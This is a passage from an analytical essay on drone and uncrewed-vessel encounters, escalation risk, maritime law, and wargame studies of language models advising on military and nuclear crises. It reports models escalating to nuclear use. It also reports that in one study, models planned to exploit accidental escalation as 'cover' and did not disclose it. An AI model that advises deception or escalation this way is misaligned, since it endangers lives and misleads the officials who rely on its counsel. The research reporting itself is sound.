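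On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a US Navy surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it was in Iranian airspace. President Trump approved a strike on Iran and then called it off at the last moment, saying the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States launched a cyberattack instead. In remarks that Lin-Greenberg quotes, Trump said "We had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

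In late August 2022, an Iranian Revolutionary Guard ship in the Gulf began towing a Saildrone, a small American surveillance vessel with a sail. It released the drone about four hours later, after an American patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. Within days, an Iranian frigate took two more out of the water in the Red Sea and released them the next morning after a confrontation with two American destroyers. Iran said the drones were a hazard to shipping.

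On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and one of them hit the drone's propeller. The operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. The United States published the drone's video and kept flying in the region.

The American response killed nobody in any of these cases, which supports Lin-Greenberg. But the cases also support his critics, because each time the rival did something that would have been far more provocative with people aboard. Iran may have chosen to shoot at the RQ-4 because it was uncrewed. One of its commanders said that an American patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard had been flying nearby, and that his forces had decided not to shoot at it. The Forge calls Iran's decision an error of judgement because Trump at first ordered a strike, though Iran narrowly avoided it.

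The Saildrone seizures also put people at risk, because the United States sent crewed warships and helicopters close to Iranian ships to recover the uncrewed vessels. If either side had fired, people could have died over equipment that neither side badly needed.

The best natural comparison between shooting down crewed and uncrewed aircraft comes from Turkey. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Relations between the countries were much the same both times, although Russia may also have been angrier about the jet because it was the second shootdown.

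The clearest case of a drone setting off serious fighting began on 10 February 2018, when an Iranian drone flew into Israeli airspace from Syria. Israel shot it down and bombed the base that had launched it. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked air defences and other military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened. The Forge argues that Iran would hardly have risked a crewed aircraft on such a flight, which seems right. But Israel started the fighting because of the intrusion, and the largest round of strikes followed the loss of a crewed jet. Even if a drone's owner does not retaliate for its loss, the other side may still retaliate for the intrusion.

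More recent incidents fit both arguments. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* contrasts Russia's use of drones and fighter jets to enter NATO airspace in 2025. Russia often flew drones into NATO countries, which usually tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not fire. Russia sent more drones than jets, and NATO shot at the drones more readily, but neither side escalated further.

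On 3 February 2026, a US Navy fighter shot down an Iranian drone that was approaching the carrier *Abraham Lincoln* in the Arabian Sea, according to *US shoots down Iranian drone approaching aircraft carrier* (Toropin and Amiri, 2026). War began 25 days later, but over Iran's nuclear programme. Iran has since claimed to have shot down an MQ-9 in August (Sputnik's *IRGC Claims Shot Down US MQ-9 Drone in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026) and an MQ-1 in November (Press TV's *Iranian Army shoots down US MQ-1 drone off southern coast*, 2026). Both outlets belong to governments with an interest in the story. Even if the claims are true, losses after a war has begun are weak evidence about restraint in the gray zone.

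### Wargames and surveys

Real cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a crew, so Lin-Greenberg simulated the same crisis with a crewed and an uncrewed aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as an American planning staff. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a small crewed aeroplane, and that its crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

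None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, and all three crewed-aircraft teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes would all be crewed-aircraft teams would be 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. The discussions also differed in tone. Members of the drone teams made jokes, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

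The drone teams still responded to the shootdown, however. One planned to escort later drone flights with fighters and threatened force if Katunia fired again. Another sent a show-of-force mission to the border. These plans put pilots within range of the missiles that had just destroyed a drone, so a restrained response to the first incident could make a second one deadlier. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones might bring a stronger response, but his teams faced only one attack.

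He also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers had saved the pilot. This suggests that officers treat an attack on people differently from an attack on a machine, even if nobody dies.

The games probably overstate how aggressively governments respond to deaths. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed all 31 people aboard, the United States sent a large naval force to the area but did not attack. China did not retaliate with force after its pilot died in the 2001 EP-3 collision. A planning staff can recommend a strike more easily than a national leader can order one. If leaders often hold back even after deaths, removing the crew makes less difference than the games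 suggest.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, tested both arguments in a single earlier experiment for *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*. In 2016 it surveyed 259 members of the American public about a territorial dispute, asking half about drones and half about crewed aircraft.

| Action that respondents approved | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Send it into disputed territory, with a 50% chance of losing it | 52% | about 42% |
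| Shoot down the rival's | 72% | 45% |
| After losing one, shoot down the next aircraft the rival sends, crewed or not | 23% | 64% |

People were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft and more willing to shoot at them, as the moral-hazard argument predicts, but much less willing to retaliate for their loss. Treating each percentage as a probability and multiplying gives a rough 8.6 per cent chance that all three steps happen with drones, compared with 12.1 per cent with crewed aircraft. Drones are therefore safer on each occasion by this estimate, but the advantage disappears if a government has about 1.4 times as many occasions to send them. The exact figure means little because approval in a survey is not the probability of a decision, but it still shows how easily more occasions to send drones could cancel the gain from restraint.

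The results also varied between countries. Among 263 people in India, the type of aircraft made no statistically significant difference to support for shooting or for escalating, and support for escalating after a drone loss was much higher than among Americans. CNAS suggests that experience of clashes with Pakistan may explain this. People in states with long-running border disputes may be less forgiving of an attack on their property. Neither experiment offers separate results for Chinese officers. CNAS also found that people who had served in the military were more willing than others to escalate over a lost drone, which is hard to reconcile with how calmly Lin-Greenberg's teams responded.

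Later work has not settled the question. In a 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg added case studies and archival research to his games and surveys. He concluded that drones lead states to use force in more situations, but that these clashes have seldom escalated so far. According to MIT, he acknowledges the moral hazard and leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous. His critics rely mainly on theory and selected incidents. The Forge criticizes earlier critics for lacking real examples, but a handful of cases chosen because they escalated cannot show how often drones cause escalation. One of its examples of machine error, the *Vincennes*, is also a poor choice because the ship's computer had tracked the airliner correctly.

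### Silence, faults and lost links

Most pilots who hear a radio warning will respond, so a ship's crew learns a little when a crewed aircraft doesn't answer. The crew may learn nothing when an uncrewed vehicle doesn't answer, because it may have no radio that can relay the call to its operator, who could be on another continent or might not be watching.

The crew may not know whether a vessel has anyone aboard. *Chinese Mine Warfare Surface Drone (USV)* (Sutton, 2026) describes two types of Chinese navy boat that can sail with or without people. Both have a cockpit and a remotely controlled weapon mount. Sutton calls the optional cockpit a standard and practical feature of such boats worldwide. But a captain who sinks one thinking it is empty could kill several sailors, and the rival would find it hard to believe this was a mistake.

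A malfunction in an uncrewed vehicle can also look like something its operator ordered. *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone* (Yaylali, 2025) reports that Turkey had to shoot down a stray drone in December 2025. Uncrewed boats and sea mines had already drifted across the Black Sea towards its coast. Turkey was at peace with both Russia and Ukraine and had good reason to assume an accident. Rivals in a dispute would be less inclined to do so. Sometimes a vehicle's owner and captor disagree about the cause. Iran said it had taken control electronically of an American RQ-170 stealth drone it captured in 2011, while American officials blamed a malfunction.

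If a vehicle loses its link to the operator, it may stop, circle, return home or carry on, depending on its programming, and the rival does not know which it will do. This makes jamming riskier. A crew may jam an approaching drone because jamming seems milder than shooting, but it could cut off the one person able to turn the drone round. If the drone then stays on course, the crew may take this as proof of an attack.

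Uncrewed vessels can already make long voyages. China Daily's *Unmanned vessel sets milestone* (2026) reported that a Chinese vessel of about 100 tons had completed an autonomous round trip of 4,206 km between Zhoushan and Sanya, on the South China Sea. Luo reports that a 12-metre law enforcement patrol boat on trial in Shenzhen follows its assigned route without constant steering and exchanges data with a control centre on shore.

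### A sensor or a bomb

On 16 June 2026, a small sea drone called a Lightfish approached and filmed a Chinese destroyer about 105 km northwest of Luzon. The drone belonged to its Californian maker, Seasats, which believes this is the first such footage by a private American firm, according to The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026). The drone costs about $240,000. InternetUA's *Американський морський дрон наблизився до китайського есмінця* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' report, says such a craft could in theory threaten a warship worth a billion dollars. It also quotes a foreign ministry, apparently China's, warning that close approaches to its warships could cause accidents.

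The destroyer's crew had no simple way to tell whether the Lightfish carried a camera or explosives, because many of these craft can carry different payloads in the same hull. A small boat full of explosives killed 17 sailors on the American destroyer *Cole* in Yemen in 2000. Seasats says its craft have met Chinese warships many times over the years, so private companies are now adding encounters that no navy ordered.

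The formula for deciding when to fire shows why crews shoot at drones so readily. If the target carries nobody, the expected deaths from a mistaken shot (*F*) are close to zero, so a captain who counts only the people in the encounter should fire on slight suspicion. But if the shot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to fighting that kills 10,000 people, *F* rises by 10 deaths. If holding fire against a real attack would lead to 37 deaths, as on the *Stark*, the captain should fire only when the probability of an attack is above 10/47, or 21 per cent. The threshold for a possible airliner in the gray zone was 96 per cent.

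Two incidents in the Red Sea suggest that crews act on weak evidence. In December 2023 the American destroyer *Mason* shot down a drone heading towards it, and officials said afterwards that they were not sure the ship had been the target (Correll, 2023, *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time*). Two months later a German frigate fired two missiles at a drone that turned out to be an American MQ-9, and both missed (Sprenger, 2024, *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*). Houthi forces were attacking ships there at the time, so a low threshold for firing made sense. Crews who use the same threshold on a gray-zone patrol, where nearly every drone is there for surveillance, will mostly shoot down drones that are not attacking them.

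### What an uncrewed patrol signals

Schelling argued that the small American garrison in West Berlin deterred the Soviet Union because its soldiers could die there. They could not have held the city, but their deaths would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of a war. Deploying a drone does not commit its owner in the same way, because there is no one aboard to die. If the owner is known not to respond to such losses, a rival can destroy or seize the drone at little risk.

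Dunley (2024), in *Small Mobile Pieces of National Sovereignty*, argues that crewed and uncrewed vessels differ in ways that affect diplomacy, signalling and escalation. The difference matters most for patrols that contest a legal claim. A government that sends a crewed warship through disputed waters shows that it will put sailors at risk for its view of the law, whereas sending an uncrewed boat risks only the boat. RAND's researchers drew a similar conclusion about deterrence from their wargame.

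Putting no crew at risk can also strengthen a threat. A government that loses no one can keep sending drones for years, while public opinion might force it to withdraw a crewed patrol after the first deaths. This persistence suits gray-zone campaigns, which depend on many small steps. It works less well for stopping a rival's small steps, because seizing a drone is one of the small steps the rival can take.

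An uncrewed vessel could also signal resolve if it were programmed never to give way. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The strategist Herman Kahn observed that a driver could win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The vessel's program would work in much the same way, but only if the rival knew about it, and navies keep such software secret. A rival captain who expects the vessel to turn may hit it, which could kill members of his own crew.

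Baker (2025) warns in *Caught in the Undertow* that uncrewed vessels may command less respect than crewed ones, which leaves them more open to seizure or destruction, and that malicious actors could use them to provoke aggression. For example, a government could send a cheap uncrewed boat into a rival's path, film the collision and publish the footage, at no risk to its own sailors.

### Is it a warship, a vessel or an object?

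Most of the relevant law is in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, whose drafters assumed that ships have crews. The United States has never ratified it but accepts its rules on navigation as customary law. Baker, a researcher at an American national laboratory who is not a lawyer, surveys the legal scholarship and finds no settled answer on what an uncrewed craft is. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* calls this the foundational question, since a state's rights at sea depend on it. Broadly, the possibilities are these:

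| Legal status | Protection from other states |
|---|---|
| Warship | No boarding or law-enforcement force, even if it breaks the rules of passage through territorial waters |
| Other government vessel on non-commercial service | Immune from seizure |
| Government device that is not a vessel | Probably immune as state property, but some lawyers dispute this |
| Private vessel | No immunity, though on the high seas its flag state has primary authority |

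Warship status is the most doubtful. Article 29 of the convention requires a warship to be "manned by a crew" under military discipline. Some lawyers argue that naval operators on shore satisfy this, because the rule was meant to distinguish state ships from privateers. Others read the words literally. Many government craft would be immune from seizure under either reading, and the difference matters more for what a coastal state may do to a vessel that acts unlawfully near its shore.

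The 2016 seizure shows how a government can avoid these questions. The United States said its glider had sovereign immunity. China called it an "unidentified object", so it did not have to claim a right to seize American property. The glider was also in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, the waters out to 200 nautical miles where a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. China had no recognised authority over foreign ships there.

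The two countries disagree more openly about surveillance. In *MAV-ISR*, a study from a law school in Chongqing, Chen (2025) describes two readings of the convention. The permissive reading allows whatever the treaty does not forbid. Article 19 bars ships in innocent passage from collecting information that harms a coastal state's defence or security, but only in territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from the coast. On this reading, uncrewed craft may therefore gather intelligence in the exclusive economic zone. On the restrictive reading, such spying threatens the coastal state and is inconsistent with the treaty's requirement that the sea be used peacefully, so the coastal state may intervene to stop it.

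The United States takes a permissive view of foreign military surveillance in exclusive economic zones, while China has long objected to it in its own. China's growing fleet of underwater drones may give it reasons to reconsider. In 2020 an Indonesian fisherman found an underwater glider that analysts matched to a Chinese design, and Indonesia's navy said the glider had no markings identifying its owner. A state that wants such a craft back has to admit sending it. Chen notes that when companies and governments operate these craft together, it is hard to prove which state is responsible, which reduces the political consequences of using them.

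Article 20 also requires submarines and other underwater vehicles to surface and show their flag in another state's territorial waters. If a glider cannot do this on request, its operator will struggle to prove that its passage is innocent.

The 1972 collision rules apply to every vessel on the high seas and connected waters, and define a vessel as a craft that can serve as transport on water. An uncrewed patrol boat probably qualifies, but a torpedo-sized glider may not. Vessels must keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", and lawyers have not agreed whether cameras and microphones are enough. Proposed codes for autonomous vehicles may settle some of these points.

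A coastguard could exploit an uncrewed boat that always obeyed the navigation rules. When two powered vessels are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard side must keep clear, so the coastguard could block the boat repeatedly by approaching from its right. The owner might then program the boat to yield less often, which would make a collision more likely. If people ended up in the water, the boat would have no crew to rescue them.

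### More encounters, fewer deaths in each

The earlier formula for the chance of wider fighting, N × p × q, covers only fighting that follows a mistaken killing. It needs an extra term for uncrewed vehicles, because a government may also retaliate over the loss of one when nobody has died.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 crewed encounters a year and a 1 in 200 chance of wider fighting. Suppose that replacing one side's crews with drones cuts the chance of a mistaken killing in each encounter by three quarters. Suppose also that the rival destroys a drone in 1 encounter in 500, and that 1 such loss in 2,000 leads to wider fighting. All these figures are invented.

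| Encounters a year | Risk through deaths | Risk through lost drones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with crews | 0.5% | – | 0.5% |
| 1,000 with drones | 0.125% | 0.1% | 0.225% |
| 2,000 with drones | 0.25% | 0.2% | 0.45% |
| 5,000 with drones | 0.625% | 0.5% | 1.125% |

On these assumptions, drones lower the risk until there are about 2.2 times as many encounters as before.

Uncrewed vehicles will very likely increase the number of encounters. SCSPI already cites drones as a main reason for the growth in American reconnaissance over the South China Sea, and a company can now send its own drones. Deaths per encounter should fall, though not to zero, because a collision with a drone can still kill a pilot or a fisherman.

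The effect of uncrewed vehicles on restraint is the hardest to predict. Nearly all the evidence concerns governments that lost a machine, and governments have shown much less restraint when a machine killed their people. In January 2024 a drone from an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and five days later the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The militia's attack was deliberate. If an uncrewed patrol boat ran down a fishing boat by mistake, the patrol boat's owner could blame a software fault, but the victims' government would have no captain to question and little reason to trust the owner's account of its own data.

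## How governments respond to the first deaths, and what AI advises

On 9 May 2013, a Philippine coastguard crew fired on a Taiwanese fishing boat in waters that both sides claim and killed a 65-year-old fisherman, Hung Shih-cheng. The crew said the boat had tried to ram them. Many people in Taiwan were furious, and President Ma Ying-jeou gave Manila 72 hours to apologise. He rejected the first apologies as inadequate, stopped new hiring of Filipino workers and sent warships to exercise near the scene. The dispute ended in August, after investigators on both sides recommended homicide charges and a personal representative of the Philippine president apologised to the family.

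Whether such a killing leads to wider fighting (*q* in the earlier formula) depends largely on what governments do in the first days. AI can affect their decisions in two ways. A machine may have caused the deaths, which changes the argument about blame, and leaders or their staffs may ask a language model what to do next.

### Why leaders retaliate, and why they wait

A leader who does nothing after a killing may lose support at home. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders also suffer politically at home if they make a threat and then back down. This makes their threats more believable but harder to withdraw, as with Ma's 72-hour deadline. Reputation abroad adds to the pressure, because a rival that kills and goes unpunished may do it again. In 2021 Allan Dafoe, Sophia Hatz and Baobao Zhang reported survey experiments in which hostile acts made people more determined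 to resist, even though the added danger should have made them more willing to give way. Concern for reputation and honour seemed to be part of the reason.

Fear of a second attack is even more dangerous, because it makes waiting look reckless. Suppose a government suspects that the killing was the start of a larger attack. Striking first would save 5,000 of its people if the suspicion is right, but would start a needless war that kills 10,000 if it is wrong. The government should strike only if it thinks a larger attack is more than 67 per cent likely, by the same formula that applies to a crew deciding whether to fire. These figures are invented. A frightened cabinet may overestimate both the probability of an attack and the benefit of striking first.

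On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. President Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to bomb the missile site responsible if this happened. Kennedy held back because he did not know whether Moscow had ordered the shot and wanted to give Nikita Khrushchev time to answer his latest offer. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's approval, so carrying out the plan would have meant retaliating against Moscow for something it had not ordered. Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, which made it easier for Khrushchev to withdraw his own from Cuba.

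Governments can also limit public anger by withholding information. In June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan Valley on their disputed border. India announced within a day that 20 of its soldiers had died, while China waited eight months to confirm four deaths of its own. Both armies sent reinforcements and India banned dozens of Chinese apps, but the two countries avoided war. Such secrecy is harder to keep when crews and drones film every encounter.

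### Blaming the machine

A government whose automated weapon has killed a rival's citizens can say that nobody meant it to happen. If the rival believes this, it has less reason to retaliate. But a government that had ordered the killing might say the same, so the claim alone is weak evidence.

Suppose the victims' government initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the killing was deliberate. It expects an innocent government to blame the software 90 per cent of the time and a guilty one 60 per cent of the time. The excuse therefore lowers its estimate only to 22 per cent. Now suppose the other side also hands over its data and switches off the system across its fleet, which an innocent government would do half the time and a guilty one only 5 per cent of the time. The estimate then falls to about 3 per cent. A real navy would hesitate to do either, because the data would reveal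 how its defences work and switching off the system would expose its ships at a tense moment.

When a government blames a killing on a software fault, a rival that believes the explanation will see the killing as less hostile but a repeat as more likely. A navy can relieve a captain who misjudged a contact, but a software fault may be present on every ship that runs the same program.

Experiments suggest that people still blame humans when a machine is involved in causing harm. James Igoe Walsh reported in 2015 that participants in a survey experiment held political and military leaders responsible even when an autonomous weapon caused the harm, and also blamed its designers and programmers. In experiments that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2020, participants blamed the human driver more than the machine when the two shared control of a car and both made a mistake. A naval officer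 who fails to stop an automated gun is in a similar position to that driver. But people judging a rival state that had just killed their fellow citizens would probably be less forgiving than the participants in these experiments.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, worry that leaders will try to blame AI. Chatbots imitate human judgment so well that people may treat them as able to bear responsibility, which would let political and military leaders "off the moral hook". If leaders expect this excuse to work at home, they may accept more risk beforehand, even if it does nothing to calm the rival.

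### The first war games with language models

Researchers have tested how language models act in a crisis by having them play war games. In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), one model played all eight invented countries in each simulation. Over 14 simulated days, it chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, with ten runs for each of three starting situations.

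All five models in the study escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow human preferences. All five models are now obsolete. The study also had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better.

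### Experts and models after a fatal AI mistake

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) added the missing comparison between people and AI in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team played senior American officials in a crisis near Taiwan. Chinese maritime militia boats were crowding an American carrier group and had fired light weapons at a helicopter without hitting anyone.

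The carrier group had a new AI-enabled defence system that could choose targets and fire by itself. In the first move, the teams recommended rules of engagement from seven options, ranging from holding fire at all costs to firing on nearby Chinese vessels. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

The second move began three days later. Whatever a team had advised, the president had allowed the use of the system. An American destroyer connected to it had opened fire on militia boats, causing heavy casualties, and people in China were treating the dead fishermen as heroes. Some teams learned that Beijing had called for calm and withdrawn its boats, while others learned that China had declared the seas around Taiwan its internal waters. The teams then chose responses from a list that included military action, diplomacy,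 sanctions and cyber operations.

The researchers gave the same material to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model simulated a discussion among six officials and then chose the team's actions, in 80 games per set-up. The two moves offered 21 actions between them. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 of them, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. These counts probably overstate the agreement, because samples of 48 and 80 can easily miss a real difference of 15 percentage points in an action that about half the teams choose.

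The models were more warlike than the experts in some ways but not in others. In the first move, all three were more likely than the experts to choose to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also preferred to let the AI system select targets while a person decided whether to fire. GPT-3.5 was the most confrontational of the three in that move, ordering fire on Chinese vessels in 23 more games per hundred than either of the others. After the killings, all three were more likely than the experts to recommend increasing domestic weapons production.

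When the briefing included the president's priorities, GPT-3.5 ordered fire on Chinese vessels in 17 more games per hundred than when the briefing omitted them, and GPT-4 became less likely to hold fire. The priorities included avoiding escalation but ranked it below protecting American lives and ships, and the models seem to have followed that ranking. A commander could cause the same problem with an instruction that looks sensible.

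The simulated discussions were poor because the officials made short speeches and hardly ever disagreed, even when the researchers told the model to make them disagree. Describing everyone on the team as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the team's choices. A staff could not rely on these models to predict how a particular group of Chinese or American leaders would react.

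Lamparth and colleagues also calculated how often teams acted aggressively after the killings, depending on their first move:

| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

These figures depend heavily on how aggression is defined. In the second move, the researchers classed only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory. They counted gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo as aggressive. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players. By this measure, the models were more likely than the experts to turn aggressive after a restrained start. GPT-4 was the closest to the human teams.

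The experts' choices changed significantly with China's posture, which suggests that what a rival says and does in the first days can influence the response. But their choices did not differ significantly between briefings that put the AI system's accuracy at 70–85 per cent and those that put it at 95–99 per cent, so officials may authorise a weapon without giving much weight to how often it is wrong.

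The players represented the country whose weapon had fired, so the game provides little evidence about what Beijing would do, which matters more for *q*.

### Frontier models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models lead both sides in 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers. The models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

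The models escalated much further than in the earlier games. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. That figure covers every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, including two levels that are threats to attack cities, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after nuclear threats or strikes.

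GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, usually because it showed restraint while its opponent escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and the median of its highest escalation level in each game rose from deploying nuclear weapons forward to threatening cities. The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios, including a plot to overthrow the government and an expected nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

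The game also included accidents, in which the program replaced a model's chosen nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Each such action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. If the chance is 10 per cent and two players each take eight such actions, the chance of at least one accident is 81 per cent. Payne found at least one in 86 per cent of games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks were accidents, although some of the paper's notes describe them as its own choice. Gemini launched one all-out nuclear attack, which it chose deliberately.

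In several of Payne's examples, models looked for an advantage in an accidental escalation when they could have told their opponent it was an accident. Claude wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing, and Gemini planned to use its new reputation for recklessness to hold on to territory. An AI adviser that reasons this way after a real malfunction could persuade a government to withhold an honest explanation that might calm its rival.

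The rules of the game explain some of this behaviour. On each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with enough territory won. Conceding therefore lost territory immediately, and the game gave no reward for avoiding war. According to one briefing, success required "decisive nuclear action". Real leaders face the opposite incentive, since even the winner of a nuclear war would lose a great deal. But the rules cannot explain the differences between models. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one slowly lost territory throughout.

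Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Stanford's Hoover Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative, co-wrote both the Rivera and Lamparth studies. She told Politico in 2025 that the models in her group's war games seemed to understand escalation but not de-escalation, and that nobody really knew why. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) also cited recent Stanford war games when reporting on the false intelligence that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

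### How much the question changes the answer

The largest of these studies points to much more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight American and Chinese models to 76 crisis scenarios written by experts. The models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Gemini chose no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers.

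Part of the contrast with Payne comes from the length of his games, which averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision independently carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used at least once in 47 per cent of games of that length. The rest of the difference probably comes from his scoring rules and the way each side's escalation provoked the other.

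Nuclear threats were more common in the benchmark. Together, threats and use made up between 8 per cent of answers (for Baidu's ERNIE) and 23 per cent (for GLM, another Chinese model). The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers matched just 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, a variation that an officer who asked only once would not see.

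Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time on average) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). This difference may be partly correct, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike had less effect, raising the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

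Even the language can matter. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in a game where one side has nuclear weapons and the other cannot retaliate. Launching always wins. The table shows how often four of the models launched, with 30 runs for each figure:

| Model | Losing, English / Japanese | Level, English / Japanese | Winning, English / Japanese |
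|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

In Japanese, Claude often brought up the moral cost of killing, which the instructions never mentioned. Touchent suggests this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on the victims. In a further test, telling Sonnet to write all its reasoning in English raised its launch rate in the winning position from 40 to 93 per cent, while telling it to use Japanese gave a rate of 37 per cent. Two armed forces could therefore ask the same model the same question in different languages and receive opposite advice.

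Researchers often suspect that models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Histories, novels and strategic studies give more space to crises that got worse than to disputes that died down. Payne mentions Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Touchent's results fit this idea, but nobody outside the developers can test it properly because the developers do not publish their training data.

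The options offered to a model also affect its answer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. The alternatives the models proposed often combined the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Real governments use such combinations during much of a crisis. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent had to present the decision as a move in a board game.

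Simple instructions can make a model more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's game with a small model from the French company Mistral. Telling the model to write down ways of reducing risk before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. The experiment used one model, one starting situation and ten runs per treatment, and it did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. The omission matters because GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's games encouraged opponents to take more.

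### From a game to a command staff

In all these games the model's choice was final. On a real staff, officers can question the advice, compare it with other evidence or ignore it. Let *h* be how often a staff would recommend a strike without AI, *m* how often the model would, and *w* the weight that the staff gives the model. A rough estimate of the new rate is

*h* + *w*(*m* − *h*).

If the staff alone would recommend a strike after 10 per cent of fatal incidents, the model would recommend one after 30 per cent, and the staff gives the model's advice a weight of one fifth, the staff's rate rises to 14 per cent. If the model would recommend a strike after only 5 per cent, the staff's rate falls to 9 per cent. War games measure the model's rate, *m*, but not the weight the staff gives it, *w*, which will probably be higher when officers are tired or short of time, or when the model's advice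 is what they hoped for.

Estimates of *h* are also poor because the human results depend so much on who plays. Lin-Greenberg's teams were readier to strike after losing an aircrew than many real leaders have been. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of university students in four simulations, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, this fell to 16 to 33 per cent, about what random guessing would achieve with three to six options. Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round. The models' explanations still stressed stability and cooperation, so staff who judged the advice by its tone could miss the escalation.

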